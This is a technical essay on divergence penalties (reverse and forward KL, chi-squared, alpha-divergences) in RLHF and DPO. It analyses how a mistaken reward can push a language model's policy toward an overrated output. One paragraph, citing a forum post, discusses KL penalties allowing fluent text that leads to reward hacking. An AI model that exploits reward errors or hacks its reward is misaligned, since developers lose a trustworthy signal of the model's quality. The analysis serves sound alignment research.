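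This choice disappears when the policy can represent any distribution. Either KL is zero only when π = π₀, so without a reward, minimizing either one recovers every peak. When a fully flexible model is fit to training texts with forward KL, the best fit reproduces those texts at their observed frequencies and puts nothing in the gaps between them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* says that forward KL forces a model to fill in those gaps, but models fill them because of the network's limits and how it generalizes.

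Even with a reward added, the best policy keeps equally scored outputs in their reference proportions under both KLs and the chi-squared penalty. If two such outputs had different ratios of policy to reference probability, moving probability between them until the ratios matched would leave the average score unchanged and, because f is strictly convex for all three penalties, reduce the divergence. So if one correct method of solving a problem starts a hundred times as common as another with the same score, it stays a hundred times as common, however small β is.

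GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this point for reverse KL and add that unequal scores produce exponential differences in probability. They also find that a forward-KL penalty on a reward objective has a different gradient from an ordinary forward-KL fit, so intuitions about such fits do not carry over. In their analysis, how many good answers the trained model still gives depends on the penalty's strength and on the size of the reward differences relative to the reference probabilities. Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that the reference seldom gives, without changing the divergence.

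*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty gives every output a nonzero probability, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. But with β = 0.05, lowering an output's score by one unit divides its relative probability by about 500 million. Forward KL reduces the probability of low-scoring outputs less sharply, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that it can still concentrate probability on one strategy. If one strategy outscores all the others by at least Δ, the others' combined share is at most β/Δ times their share under the reference. For β = 0.05 and Δ = 1, strategies that made up half of the reference's responses shrink to at most 2.5 per cent.

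Language models are not fully flexible, so a small β can again favour a single correct answer over varied ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes this qualitative prediction for a network that cannot represent the full range of correct answers without some errors. Suppose the network can give either varied answers that are right 99 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 1 nat, or one answer that is always right, at 7 nats. The single answer gains 0.01 in reward and adds 6β in penalty, so it scores higher once β falls below about 0.0017. A fully flexible policy could keep the variety and drop only the errors.

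This is consistent with evidence from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger "teacher". *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao et al., 2024) found neither mode-seeking nor mean-seeking behavior, and forward and reverse KL led to the same solution with enough training. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that this equivalence assumes a student with enough capacity and exact optimization, conditions that rarely hold in practice.

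Reinforcement learning can preserve old skills better than supervised fine-tuning, even though supervised fine-tuning uses forward KL, the "mass-covering" divergence. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates this with a policy that has one peak for old behaviour and another for new. Fitting the new data with forward KL pulls mass away from the old peak to cover the new target, while the reverse-KL fit shifts the new peak and leaves the old one in place. Forward KL covers the target, which here is only the new behaviour, and this does not ensure that the model keeps its old behaviour.

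Direct comparisons of the two penalties also disagree. In mathematical training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from reverse KL and suggests this was probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results from forward KL, measured from a makeshift distribution derived from the current policy. It argues that forward KL penalizes only the complete loss of a plausible token. That isn't quite right, since halving an output's probability p already adds 0.19p to forward KL, compared with 0.15p to reverse KL. The penalties differ more when a rare token's probability rises, because the forward KL penalty barely depends on how rare the token was. That would help exploration, but it would also help overrated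 outputs just as much.

### Between the two KLs, and beyond them

Minka's examples belong to a one-parameter family, the *alpha-divergences*. In the notation used here,

D_α = [1 − Σ π₀(y)^α π(y)^(1−α)] / (α(1 − α)),

with limits taken at α = 0 and α = 1. The chi-squared penalty is α = −1, reverse KL is α = 0 and forward KL is α = 1. Halfway between the KLs, at α = ½, lies the squared Hellinger distance, 2 Σ (√π − √π₀)². All members have the same local curvature.

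Under Minka's α-divergence, the penalty for removing an output of probability p is p/(1 − α) for α < 1 and infinite for α ≥ 1. Replacing α with 1 − α swaps the two policies, so the penalty for raising a sufficiently rare output to probability ε is ε/α for α > 0. For α between 0 and 1, the range between the two KL divergences, both penalties are finite, and changing α to lower one raises the other. At α = ½, each is twice the probability mass removed or added. For negative α, the penalty for raising an output grows as a power of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

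Other divergences combine the two KLs differently. Shannon shows that the second derivative f″ of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to the common curvature, is the harmonic mean of the two KLs' second derivatives. For Hellinger it is the geometric mean, and for the Jeffreys divergence, here the plain average of the two KLs, it is the arithmetic mean. A harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric mean, which never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so for any change the Jensen–Shannon penalty is at most the Hellinger penalty, which is at most the Jeffreys penalty.

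| Divergence | Raising a rare output to ε | Removing an output | Moving 0.01 from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (α = −1) | ε²/(2p) | p/2 | 50 |
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | ε(log(ε/p) − 1) | p | 0.082 |
| Jeffreys | ½ε log(ε/p) | infinite | 0.046 |
| Hellinger (α = ½) | 2ε | 2p | 0.020 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.39ε | 1.39p | 0.014 |
| Forward KL (α = 1) | ε | infinite | 0.010 |

Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, propose replacing the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" with two numbers called *tail weights*. The left weight L is defined by f″ behaving like t^(−L) near t = 0, and the right weight R by f″ behaving like t^(R−3) at large ratios t. The penalty for removing an output entirely is finite only if L is below 2. The penalty per unit of mass added to a rare output stays bounded, however rare the output, only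 if R is below 2. With the policy as the first argument, the weights (L, R) are (1, 2) for reverse KL, (2, 1) for forward KL, (0, 3) for chi-squared, (1, 1) for Jensen–Shannon and (2, 2) for Jeffreys. Jensen–Shannon and Jeffreys are neither mode-seeking nor mass-covering, but Jensen–Shannon keeps both penalties bounded while Jeffreys bounds neither.

When both weights are below 2, the whole divergence is bounded. The scaled Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 4 log 2, or about 2.77, so a penalty with β = 0.05 never exceeds 0.14, even if the policy no longer produces any output the reference would. *Beyond Reverse KL*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, used Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and alpha-divergences as penalties in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It reports a balance between alignment and diversity of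 output. But diversity among ordinary answers is different from resistance to a rare, badly overrated one, and the table gives no reason to expect a bounded divergence to provide that resistance.

The opposite extreme is a limit on the largest ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës show that as the Rényi order goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the maximum of π/π₀, which does not depend on how much mass has moved. Raising D from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gives log 10, or 2.3, whereas the reverse KL is 0.000014. A cap of 1,000 on the ratio would keep D at or below one response in a thousand, whatever its score. The cap would do little to stop removals, because the rule for restricting the reference to a set holds at every Rényi order. Dropping C therefore still gives a divergence of only 0.010.

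Sason describes a family that connects this limit with total variation. For a chosen threshold γ, the E_γ divergence adds up the amounts by which outputs' probabilities exceed γ times their reference probabilities. At γ = 1 it is total variation, and it is zero exactly when no ratio exceeds γ. With γ = 1,000, the move from A to D gives 0.009. A penalty based on this divergence is therefore zero up to the threshold and at most β per unit of probability mass beyond it, so a large enough score still pushes D's ratio above the threshold unless there is a hard cap on the ratio.

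## How far a mistaken reward can move the policy

The curves give the penalty for a policy change of known size. During training, that size depends on the balance between the penalty and the score. To find how far a wrong score moves the policy, we therefore need to solve for the best policy under the penalized objective.

### From scores to probability ratios

Suppose for now that the policy can represent any distribution. Adding a little probability to output y raises the average score at the rate r̂(y) and the penalty at the rate βf′(t), where t = π(y)/π₀(y). At the best policy, no transfer of probability between two outputs brings a net gain. The difference between the two rates is therefore the same number λ for every output that the policy still produces:

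r̂(y) − β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) = λ.

λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. If the policy has dropped an output, the left side at t = 0 is at most λ, so bringing the output back would not pay. The derivative f′ is the *link function* between ratios and scores. Its inverse turns each score into a ratio, t = (f′)⁻¹((r̂ − λ)/β).

| Penalty | f′(t) | Ratio under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
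| Reverse KL | log t + 1 | proportional to exp(r̂/β) |
| Forward KL | −1/t | β/(λ − r̂), with λ above every score |
| Chi-squared | t − 1 | 1 + (r̂ − λ)/β, or 0 where this is negative |

Under reverse KL, each extra β of score multiplies an output's ratio by e, or about 2.7. Under the chi-squared penalty, each extra β adds 1 to the ratio, and outputs with low enough scores get zero probability. Under forward KL, the effect depends on how close the score is to λ, and the ratio grows without limit as the score approaches λ. Total variation has no invertible link function, because its derivative is −½ for every ratio below 1 and ½ for every ratio above 1.

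### One overrated output in a million

Suppose that every possible output is worth 0, and that the reward model scores all of them correctly except D, which has a reference probability of one in a million. The model gives D a score of Δ. The other outputs all have the same score, so they share a single ratio t₀. Subtracting their optimality condition from D's gives

Δ/β = f′(t_D) − f′(t₀).

When D makes up half the policy, its ratio is 500,000 and every other output's ratio is ½. The link functions then give the value of Δ/β at which this happens:

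- forward KL: 1/½ − 1/500,000 ≈ 2
- reverse KL: log 500,000 − log ½ = log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8
- chi-squared: 500,000 − ½ ≈ 500,000

D therefore receives half of the policy's probability when β falls to about Δ/2 under forward KL, Δ/13.8 under reverse KL and Δ/500,000 under the chi-squared penalty. All three penalties have the same local curvature, so we cannot predict this difference from the curvature. The table gives D's probability at other values of β.

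| β | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10Δ | 0.00000111 | 0.00000111 | 0.00000110 |
| Δ | 0.001 | 0.0000027 | 0.0000020 |
| Δ/2 | 0.50 | 0.0000074 | 0.0000030 |
| Δ/10 | 0.90 | 0.022 | 0.000011 |
| Δ/20 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.000021 |
| Δ/500,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |

The row for Δ/20 corresponds to an error of one unit of reward at β = 0.05. At that setting, a policy with the usual reverse-KL penalty produces D almost every time, while a policy with a chi-squared penalty produces it in about 21 of every million outputs.

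Forward KL fails first because its link function has a pole. While D is still rare, the other outputs have ratios near 1, so λ is near β. As Δ approaches β, λ − Δ shrinks toward zero and D's ratio rises sharply. λ then has to rise to stay above Δ, which lowers every other output's ratio to about β/Δ. This depends little on how rare D was at the start. If D started a thousand times rarer, its threshold would still be Δ/2 under forward KL, but it would be Δ/20.7 under reverse KL and Δ/500,000,000 under chi-squared.

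The reverse-KL transition is also quite sudden. D's share rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent as β falls from Δ/9.2 to Δ/18.4, so halving β could take a developer from rarely seeing the error to seeing it in almost every output. Below about Δ/17, reverse KL gives D an even larger share than forward KL does, because forward KL heavily penalizes a policy that nearly eliminates all the other outputs. The transition is most abrupt under total variation, where D's share stays at one in a million until β falls below Δ, and then the best policy produces only D.

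These figures describe the best policy, which training may never reach. If D never appears in a training run's hundred thousand samples, the run gets no direct signal to raise D's probability. Training can more easily find an error that affects a whole class of rare outputs, and the same formulas apply with p as the reference probability of the class.

### Small errors and the policy's sensitivity

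Near the reference policy, as the quadratic form showed, a small reward error e(y) changes the probability of y by π₀(y)(e(y) − E[e])/β under all three smooth penalties, where E[e] is the average error under the reference. The same error can have very different effects once real differences in reward have moved the policy. Wu and colleagues calculate the derivative of the best policy with respect to each score. For a small error, their result implies a change of

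T(y)(e(y) − ē)/β, with T(y) = π₀(y)/f″(t),

where ē is the average error weighted by T. At the reference policy T is just π₀, which gives the formula above. Elsewhere it is π for reverse KL and π²/π₀ for forward KL. For the chi-squared penalty it stays at π₀, provided the policy has not dropped any outputs.

Suppose an output's real quality has already raised its share of the policy from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent, and the reward model then overrates it by 0.1β. Its share rises to 10.9 per cent under reverse KL and 17.4 per cent under forward KL, but only to 10.001 per cent under chi-squared. Forward KL is the most sensitive to errors on outputs that training has already made much more likely, which are the outputs the policy will sample most.

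Wu and colleagues use this sensitivity to decide which outputs people should compare when the developer keeps collecting comparisons during training. One of their algorithms adds a bonus to the scores of outputs whose reward is uncertain, but calculating the bonus requires solving an optimization problem in every round. Another algorithm needs less computation. It draws outputs in proportion to T, so people compare the outputs where a reward error would shift the policy most. Under reverse KL, this means sampling from the current policy. T can be close to zero for an output whose score is badly wrong, so in some rounds the algorithm draws one output from a version of T tilted toward high scores and the other from a version tilted toward low scores.

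Without the bonus, the shortfall from the best penalized policy provably shrinks in proportion to 1/T′, where T′ is the number of comparisons. With the bonus, the total shortfall over all rounds provably grows only as log T′. The second result relies on the fact that a reward error lowers the penalized objective by at most a constant times the average squared error, divided by β. The loss is quadratic because the objective is flat at its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little. Both results count the penalty as part of the objective, so neither directly bounds the loss in true quality.

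The constants in these bounds depend on f. Wu and colleagues find that they equal 1 for reverse KL, are at least 1 for forward KL, and fall below 1 for two other penalties, t log t + (t − 1)² and t log t − log t. In simulations with ten possible outputs and a 25-dimensional linear reward, those two penalties gave smaller shortfalls than reverse KL. But their curvatures at t = 1 are 3 and 2, compared with 1 for reverse KL, so at equal β they are stronger penalties near the reference. If both are rescaled to a curvature of 1, the constant in the log T′ bound is at least 1 for each, no smaller than for reverse KL. The simulations therefore don't show whether these penalties did better because of their shape or only because they were stronger.

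### Training on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reads the optimality condition in the other direction. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown λ cancels. A developer can therefore train the policy without a reward model, so that the policy's implied rewards predict people's choices. For a preferred answer with ratio t_w and a rejected one with ratio t_l, the loss is −log σ(βf′(t_w) − βf′(t_l)), where σ is the logistic function. The original DPO used reverse KL, which makes the argument of σ equal to β log(t_w/t_l).

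Wang and colleagues extend this to other divergences in a method called f-DPO. Their first formula treats the unknown constant as a factor multiplying every ratio, which works only for reverse KL, where a factor inside the logarithm becomes a constant outside it. They then start again with the constant subtracted from the reward. But the requirement that no probability be negative still adds a term α(y) to the equation for any output at exactly zero probability, and this term doesn't cancel because it differs from output to output.

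One solution is to use only divergences whose link function f′ is undefined at t = 0. For reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences between the two KLs, f′ falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The best policy then gives nonzero probability to every output the reference can produce, and α(y) is always zero. The chi-squared penalty fails this condition because its f′(0) is finite, at −1, and total variation fails because its f′ has no inverse.

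Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human comparisons with several of these links. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, 67.2 per cent, and the least varied responses. Jensen–Shannon reached 66.8 per cent. Forward KL reached only 54.3 per cent but had the most varied responses. Its low accuracy may be partly because its link never rises above zero, so raising a preferred answer above its reference probability, however far, can add at most β to the implied reward difference. These results measure agreement with human preferences and provide little evidence about resistance to reward errors.

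### Mixing chi-squared with KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, wanted to use the chi-squared penalty in DPO because it restrains rare outputs more strongly. To get around the problem at zero, they add reverse KL to it:

f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t, with link f′(t) = t + log t.

For large ratios, t is much larger than log t, so the policy responds to high scores almost as it would under the chi-squared penalty alone. D's threshold, for instance, stays at about Δ/500,000. For ratios near zero, log t dominates and keeps every probability positive, as the DPO derivation requires. The KL penalty has no other role in the theory, and Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantees with any positive weight up to 1 on it. The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of the DPO code. In its theoretical form, it also clips the difference in implied rewards.

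If true rewards range from 0 to R, no output's ratio under the best mixed-penalty policy can exceed 1 + R/β. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so at least one output has a ratio of 1 or less, and its link value is at most 1. Link values differ by at most R/β, so the highest link value is at most 1 + R/β. A link value is the ratio plus its logarithm. The highest ratio is at least 1, so its logarithm is not negative, and the ratio is therefore at most 1 + R/β.

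The corresponding limit for reverse KL is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the previous limit is 21 and the reverse KL limit is about 485 million. Forward KL has no limit that holds for every reference probability when R exceeds β.

### An example with four answers

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible answers. A safe answer has a reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. Two rare answers each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. A fourth answer, also with a reward of 0, has the remaining probability. The reward model must be one of two candidate reward functions, which differ only in which rare answer gets a reward of 1.

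Sometimes neither rare answer appears in the data, so both candidate reward models fit equally well and training may pick the wrong one. The policy is then trained on a score of 1 for a worthless answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the probability of a dataset with neither rare answer is at least 0.06. This probability approaches 0.135 for large n.

Under reverse KL, the worthless answer becomes more likely than the safe one once β falls below 1/(2 log n), which is about 0.054 for n = 10,000 comparisons. At β = 0.05, the worthless answer has a probability of 69 per cent, and the safe answer's probability falls from 50 to 31 per cent. The average true reward drops from the reference policy's 0.25 to 0.16, so training has made the model worse. Under the mixed penalty with the same β, the worthless answer has a probability of 0.05 per cent, and the average true reward is almost exactly ½.

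The example may also help explain why DPO can reduce the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers in its training data. In the example, the safe answer loses probability to an answer that is not in the data.

Raising β fixes this one-prompt case. With reverse KL and β = 0.1, the worthless answer has a probability of only 1.5 per cent and the average true reward is 0.49. Huang and colleagues' claim that no β works depends on a second construction in an appendix, which adds an equally common prompt with the same reference probabilities. On this prompt, the safe answer has a true reward of only log 2/(2 log n), or about 0.038 for 10,000 comparisons, and all the others have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores these answers correctly, but the difference is so small that the policy can take full advantage of it only if β is small.

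Every β is then too low for one prompt or too high for the other. The policy falls short of always giving the safe answer by at least 1/16 when β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by at least log 2/(16 log n) when β is larger. Adding a supervised term on the reference's own outputs, which is equivalent to a forward-KL penalty, doesn't help at any weight, because the right and wrong policies have the same forward KL from the reference.

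With 10,000 comparisons, the shortfall guaranteed at larger β is only 0.0047, so the example does not show that reverse KL must do badly on a dataset of that size. The example is about how fast the loss shrinks with more data. To halve a loss proportional to 1/log n, a developer has to square the number of comparisons. The mixed penalty's loss in this example shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons are enough.

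### What the guarantee assumes

The general result compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n), where C = Σ π*(y)²/π₀(y).

C measures how well the reference covers π*, and equals one plus twice the chi-squared penalty for moving from π₀ to π*. It is 1 when π* is the reference itself and 2 when π* always gives the safe answer. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and V bounds the differences between their implied rewards. Methods without this protection need data that cover every policy they might produce, whereas χPO needs only data that cover the policy it is compared with. The proof works because the chi-squared divergence also limits how much a policy can amplify the reward model's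 average error.

The assumptions are fairly demanding. Answers in the data must come from the reference policy, and human choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The set of available policies must include the one that is best under the penalized objective, and training must find the policy that best fits the data. The suitable β also depends on C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. Setting β without knowing C still gives a guarantee, but with C in place of √C. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

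Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model and can, for example, be cyclic (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). An iterative version of χPO still works when, for every policy, the reference covers some policy that does well against it.

They also analyse ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. A raw chi-squared penalty is hard to estimate there because one sample with a very large ratio π/π₀ can dominate the estimate. They replace Σ π²/π₀ with Σ π²/(π₀ + ηπ), which can never exceed 1/η. If η is β/(8R), where R is the largest possible reward, β times the penalty can still reach 8R, which is large enough to deter a change.

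### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. For 512 posts, GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
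| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO holds up far better when the penalty is weak or training is long. At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, however, the two methods are indistinguishable, and this is the best setting for both. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to a bad choice of β, and leaves open whether it beats a well-tuned DPO. It covers only two values of β, a factor of ten apart, and χPO lost 8 points itself over four passes at the larger one.

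The penalty in these runs was also usually weaker than the one in the theory. Large ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the link t^a + γ log t and searched over a few values of a and γ for each β, parameters that DPO doesn't have. In five of the six settings, the values they report correspond to a = ¼. With that exponent and γ = 0.1, an output with a reference probability of one in a million reaches probability one half at about β = Δ/27. This is much closer to the Δ/13.8 for reverse KL than to the Δ/500,000 for the theoretical penalty. The results support a penalty somewhat stronger than reverse KL for large ratios, but they provide little evidence about the chi-squared penalty itself.

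### The cost of caution

The optimality condition uses the score, not the true reward, so a penalty that limits an overrated output limits an equally rare good output with the same score by the same amount. Suppose D's score of 1 is correct and every other output is worth 0. For example, D might be the one correct proof among a million plausible attempts. With β = 0.05, the average true reward is 0.998 under the reverse-KL policy and 0.000021 under the chi-squared policy.

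If a chi-squared penalty is weak enough for D to dominate, with its reference probability of one in a million, it will restrain almost no reward errors on common answers. For D to get half the policy, β would have to be about 0.000002. In the earlier four-output example, A and B had reference probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29. At this β, overrating B by about 0.000007 relative to A would be enough to reduce A's probability to zero.

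Huang and colleagues' one-prompt example has the same symmetry. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, the reverse-KL policy gets an average true reward of 0.16 if training picks the wrong candidate and 0.84 if it picks the right one. If each pick is equally likely, the average is ½, the same as for the mixed penalty. For their lower bound, they assume that ties always break the wrong way, which a worst-case analysis allows. In this example, the chi-squared penalty makes the outcome safer but no better on average. It would raise the average only if high scores on rare outputs were wrong more often than right, or if the errors were larger than the genuine gains.

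## From single tokens to whole responses

The examples so far have treated an output as one item with one probability. A response, however, is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is a product:

π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

"Rare" means different things for a token and for a response. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, no single token is surprising, yet the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Almost any long response is far rarer than output D, which has a probability of one in a million. For long texts, it makes more sense to think of D as a class of responses, such as all those that use a particular trick.

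Responses routinely contain tokens to which the model assigned a low probability. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, sampled text from a 30-billion-parameter model and found that 7.8 per cent of the tokens had a probability of 1 per cent or less when they were sampled. At that rate, a 500-token response contains about 39 such tokens.

### Sums and products

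Since probabilities multiply along a response, log-ratios add, and so does reverse KL:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σᵢ E_π[KL between the two policies' distributions for token i].

The average is over preceding text sampled from the new policy. Forward KL follows the same rule but averages over text sampled from the reference. The rule holds whether or not the tokens depend on one another.

The chi-squared penalty, by contrast, multiplies across independent tokens once 1 is added to it. Expanding the square gives 1 + Σ(π − π₀)²/π₀ = Σ π²/π₀, and the sum over whole responses is the product of the same sums for the individual tokens.

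Suppose the reference chooses between two equally likely words at every position, and training shifts each choice to 0.55 against 0.45. For one token, Σ(π − π₀)²/π₀ is 0.01, so the chi-squared penalty is half that, 0.005, and reverse KL is also about 0.005. Over 500 tokens, reverse KL adds up to about 2.5 nats. For chi-squared, one plus the sum is multiplied across tokens, which gives 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Subtracting one and halving gives a penalty of about 72.

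| Tokens | Reverse KL | Chi-squared penalty | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 72 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10,500 | 0.89 |

The quadratic approximation is excellent for each token, and the sum of the 500 token-level approximations still matches reverse KL. But the quadratic form for the whole response, which is the chi-squared penalty, is about 29 times too large because the small changes to tokens add up to a large change in the response.

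The average probability ratio over the new policy's own responses is 145, but a typical response has a ratio of only about 12, which is e^2.5. The average is much higher because a minority of responses contain unusually many of the favoured words and so have very large ratios.

A chi-squared penalty on whole responses is therefore hard to use with one fixed β, since the penalty for the same slight shift in wording grows thousands of times larger as responses get longer. A developer can instead compute the penalty for each token and add up the results, which gives 2.5 here. But that sum is a different penalty. The guarantees that Huang and colleagues proved for χPO concern the ratios of whole responses, and limiting each token's ratio does little to limit the ratio of the whole response. If all 500 tokens have a ratio of 1.1, the response has a ratio of about 5 × 10²⁰.

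### A change of plan

Suppose the reference uses a certain approach to a task 1 per cent of the time, and training makes the policy use it every time. The new policy is the reference restricted to that approach, so by the earlier rule its reverse KL is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, this is less than 0.005 nats per token. With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the objective, and would subtract the same amount for a response ten times as long.

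The 55-to-45 shift in wording has a KL penalty of 5.0 nats over the same 1,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the penalty for abandoning the usual plan altogether, though a reader would hardly notice the shift. Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty on the whole response makes this imbalance much worse. The penalty becomes 49.5 for the change of plan and about 10,500 for the shift in wording.

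This arithmetic underlies a common suspicion that a KL penalty constrains wording more than plans. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* is a forum post about whether such limits prevent unexpected solutions. One commenter suggests that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, preventing gibberish but still allowing long, fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

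The suspicion is partly right. KL depends only on how improbable the new behaviour was under the reference, not on whether it involves wording or a plan. A habit of wording can add as little KL as a plan does. For example, opening every response with a phrase that the reference uses 1 per cent of the time also adds 4.6 nats. A plan can add much more if it needs many unusual decisions. Ten independent choices that the reference makes 1 per cent of the time each add 46 nats in total, a penalty of 2.3 units of reward at β = 0.05. The penalty is therefore large for repeated departures from the reference and small for a single departure, even when everything afterwards depends on it.

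The penalty is even smaller if the policy changes its behaviour only in unusual circumstances. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two policies that differ by 1 nat in one context and agree everywhere else. If that context comes up with probability p, the total KL is p. The total can therefore be low even if the policy changes drastically in a rare context.

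The forum post proposes limiting changes in the distribution of outcomes instead of actions. The divergence between two outcome distributions can't exceed the divergence between the text distributions that produce them (the data-processing inequality), so a limit on the texts already limits the outcomes. A penalty on outcomes alone would let wording change freely and could penalize a change of plan much more heavily. But the developer would need a reliable way to sort responses by outcome, and errors in that sorting could be as exploitable as errors in the reward.

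### Where training changes a response

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Sparse but Critical*. They compared the next-token distributions of a 32-billion-parameter model with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, at each position in the trained versions' responses. The distributions were almost identical to the original model's at more than 83 per cent of positions for one version and more than 98 per cent for the other. The differences were largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end.

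They then let the original model write the answers but took tokens from the trained model at some of the positions where the two disagreed. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, replacing fewer than 4 per cent of the tokens, or fewer than 40 per response, raised accuracy from about 8 per cent to the trained model's 25 per cent. In the reverse swap, fewer than 30 tokens from the original model brought the trained model back down to about 8 per cent.

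So a large change in results can come from a few decisions, as in the plan example. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so not all training produces this pattern. But the version with 83 per cent of positions unchanged had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why its changes were sparse. The tokens that changed most also included common function words and pieces of equations, which probably weren't all choices of plan.

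A direct test would use a reward with two known errors, one about wording and one about plans, and measure how strong a penalty must be to suppress each. Meng and colleagues studied rewards that check the final answer, so their results show where training acts but not which errors a penalty would stop.

### Ratio limits on each update

The limits on each update are measured from the sampling policy, μ, because μ produced the batch. The training objective estimates how much changing one token would help, assuming the rest of the response is sampled from μ, and this estimate becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from μ.

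PPO, the standard method, computes the ratio r = π/μ for each sampled token and an *advantage* A, which says how much better the response scored than expected. A popular variant called GRPO gets the advantage by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive and r has passed 1.2, the expression is flat and the token stops contributing to the update. The same happens if the advantage is negative and r has fallen below 0.8. PPO never blocks a change that brings r back toward 1.

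Qi and colleagues object that the probability ratio of one sampled token is a very noisy estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved. In their example above, clipping blocks a rise in a token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, which moves almost no probability, but may allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

Clipping limits how fast a token's probability can rise, but not how high it can eventually go. A token whose probability rises by the full 20 per cent in every batch goes from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in 26 batches. Clipping also does little to limit the ratio for a whole response, because 500 tokens that each have a permitted ratio of 1.2 give a response ratio of about 4 × 10³⁹.

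### Limits on probability mass

Qi and colleagues' alternative, DPPO, drops a token from the update only if the update would push the token's probability further from its probability under μ and the divergence between the two next-token distributions already exceeds a threshold. Computing that divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats all the other tokens as one, which reduces total variation to |π − μ| for the sampled token. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

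To study stability, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to be able to solve, so a sound method should approach 100 per cent accuracy on them. Methods with no limit eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to the maximum. Blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by at least 0.5 in responses with a negative advantage was enough to prevent the collapse, although these made up no more than 0.5 per cent of all updates. Blocking only cuts of 0.8 or more did not prevent it.

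This is good evidence that large losses of probability mass destabilize training, but the losses in question are much larger than the one in the example. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the probability mass. Most of the paper's large runs with this version of DPPO used a threshold of 0.2, so DPPO would have allowed that fall too.

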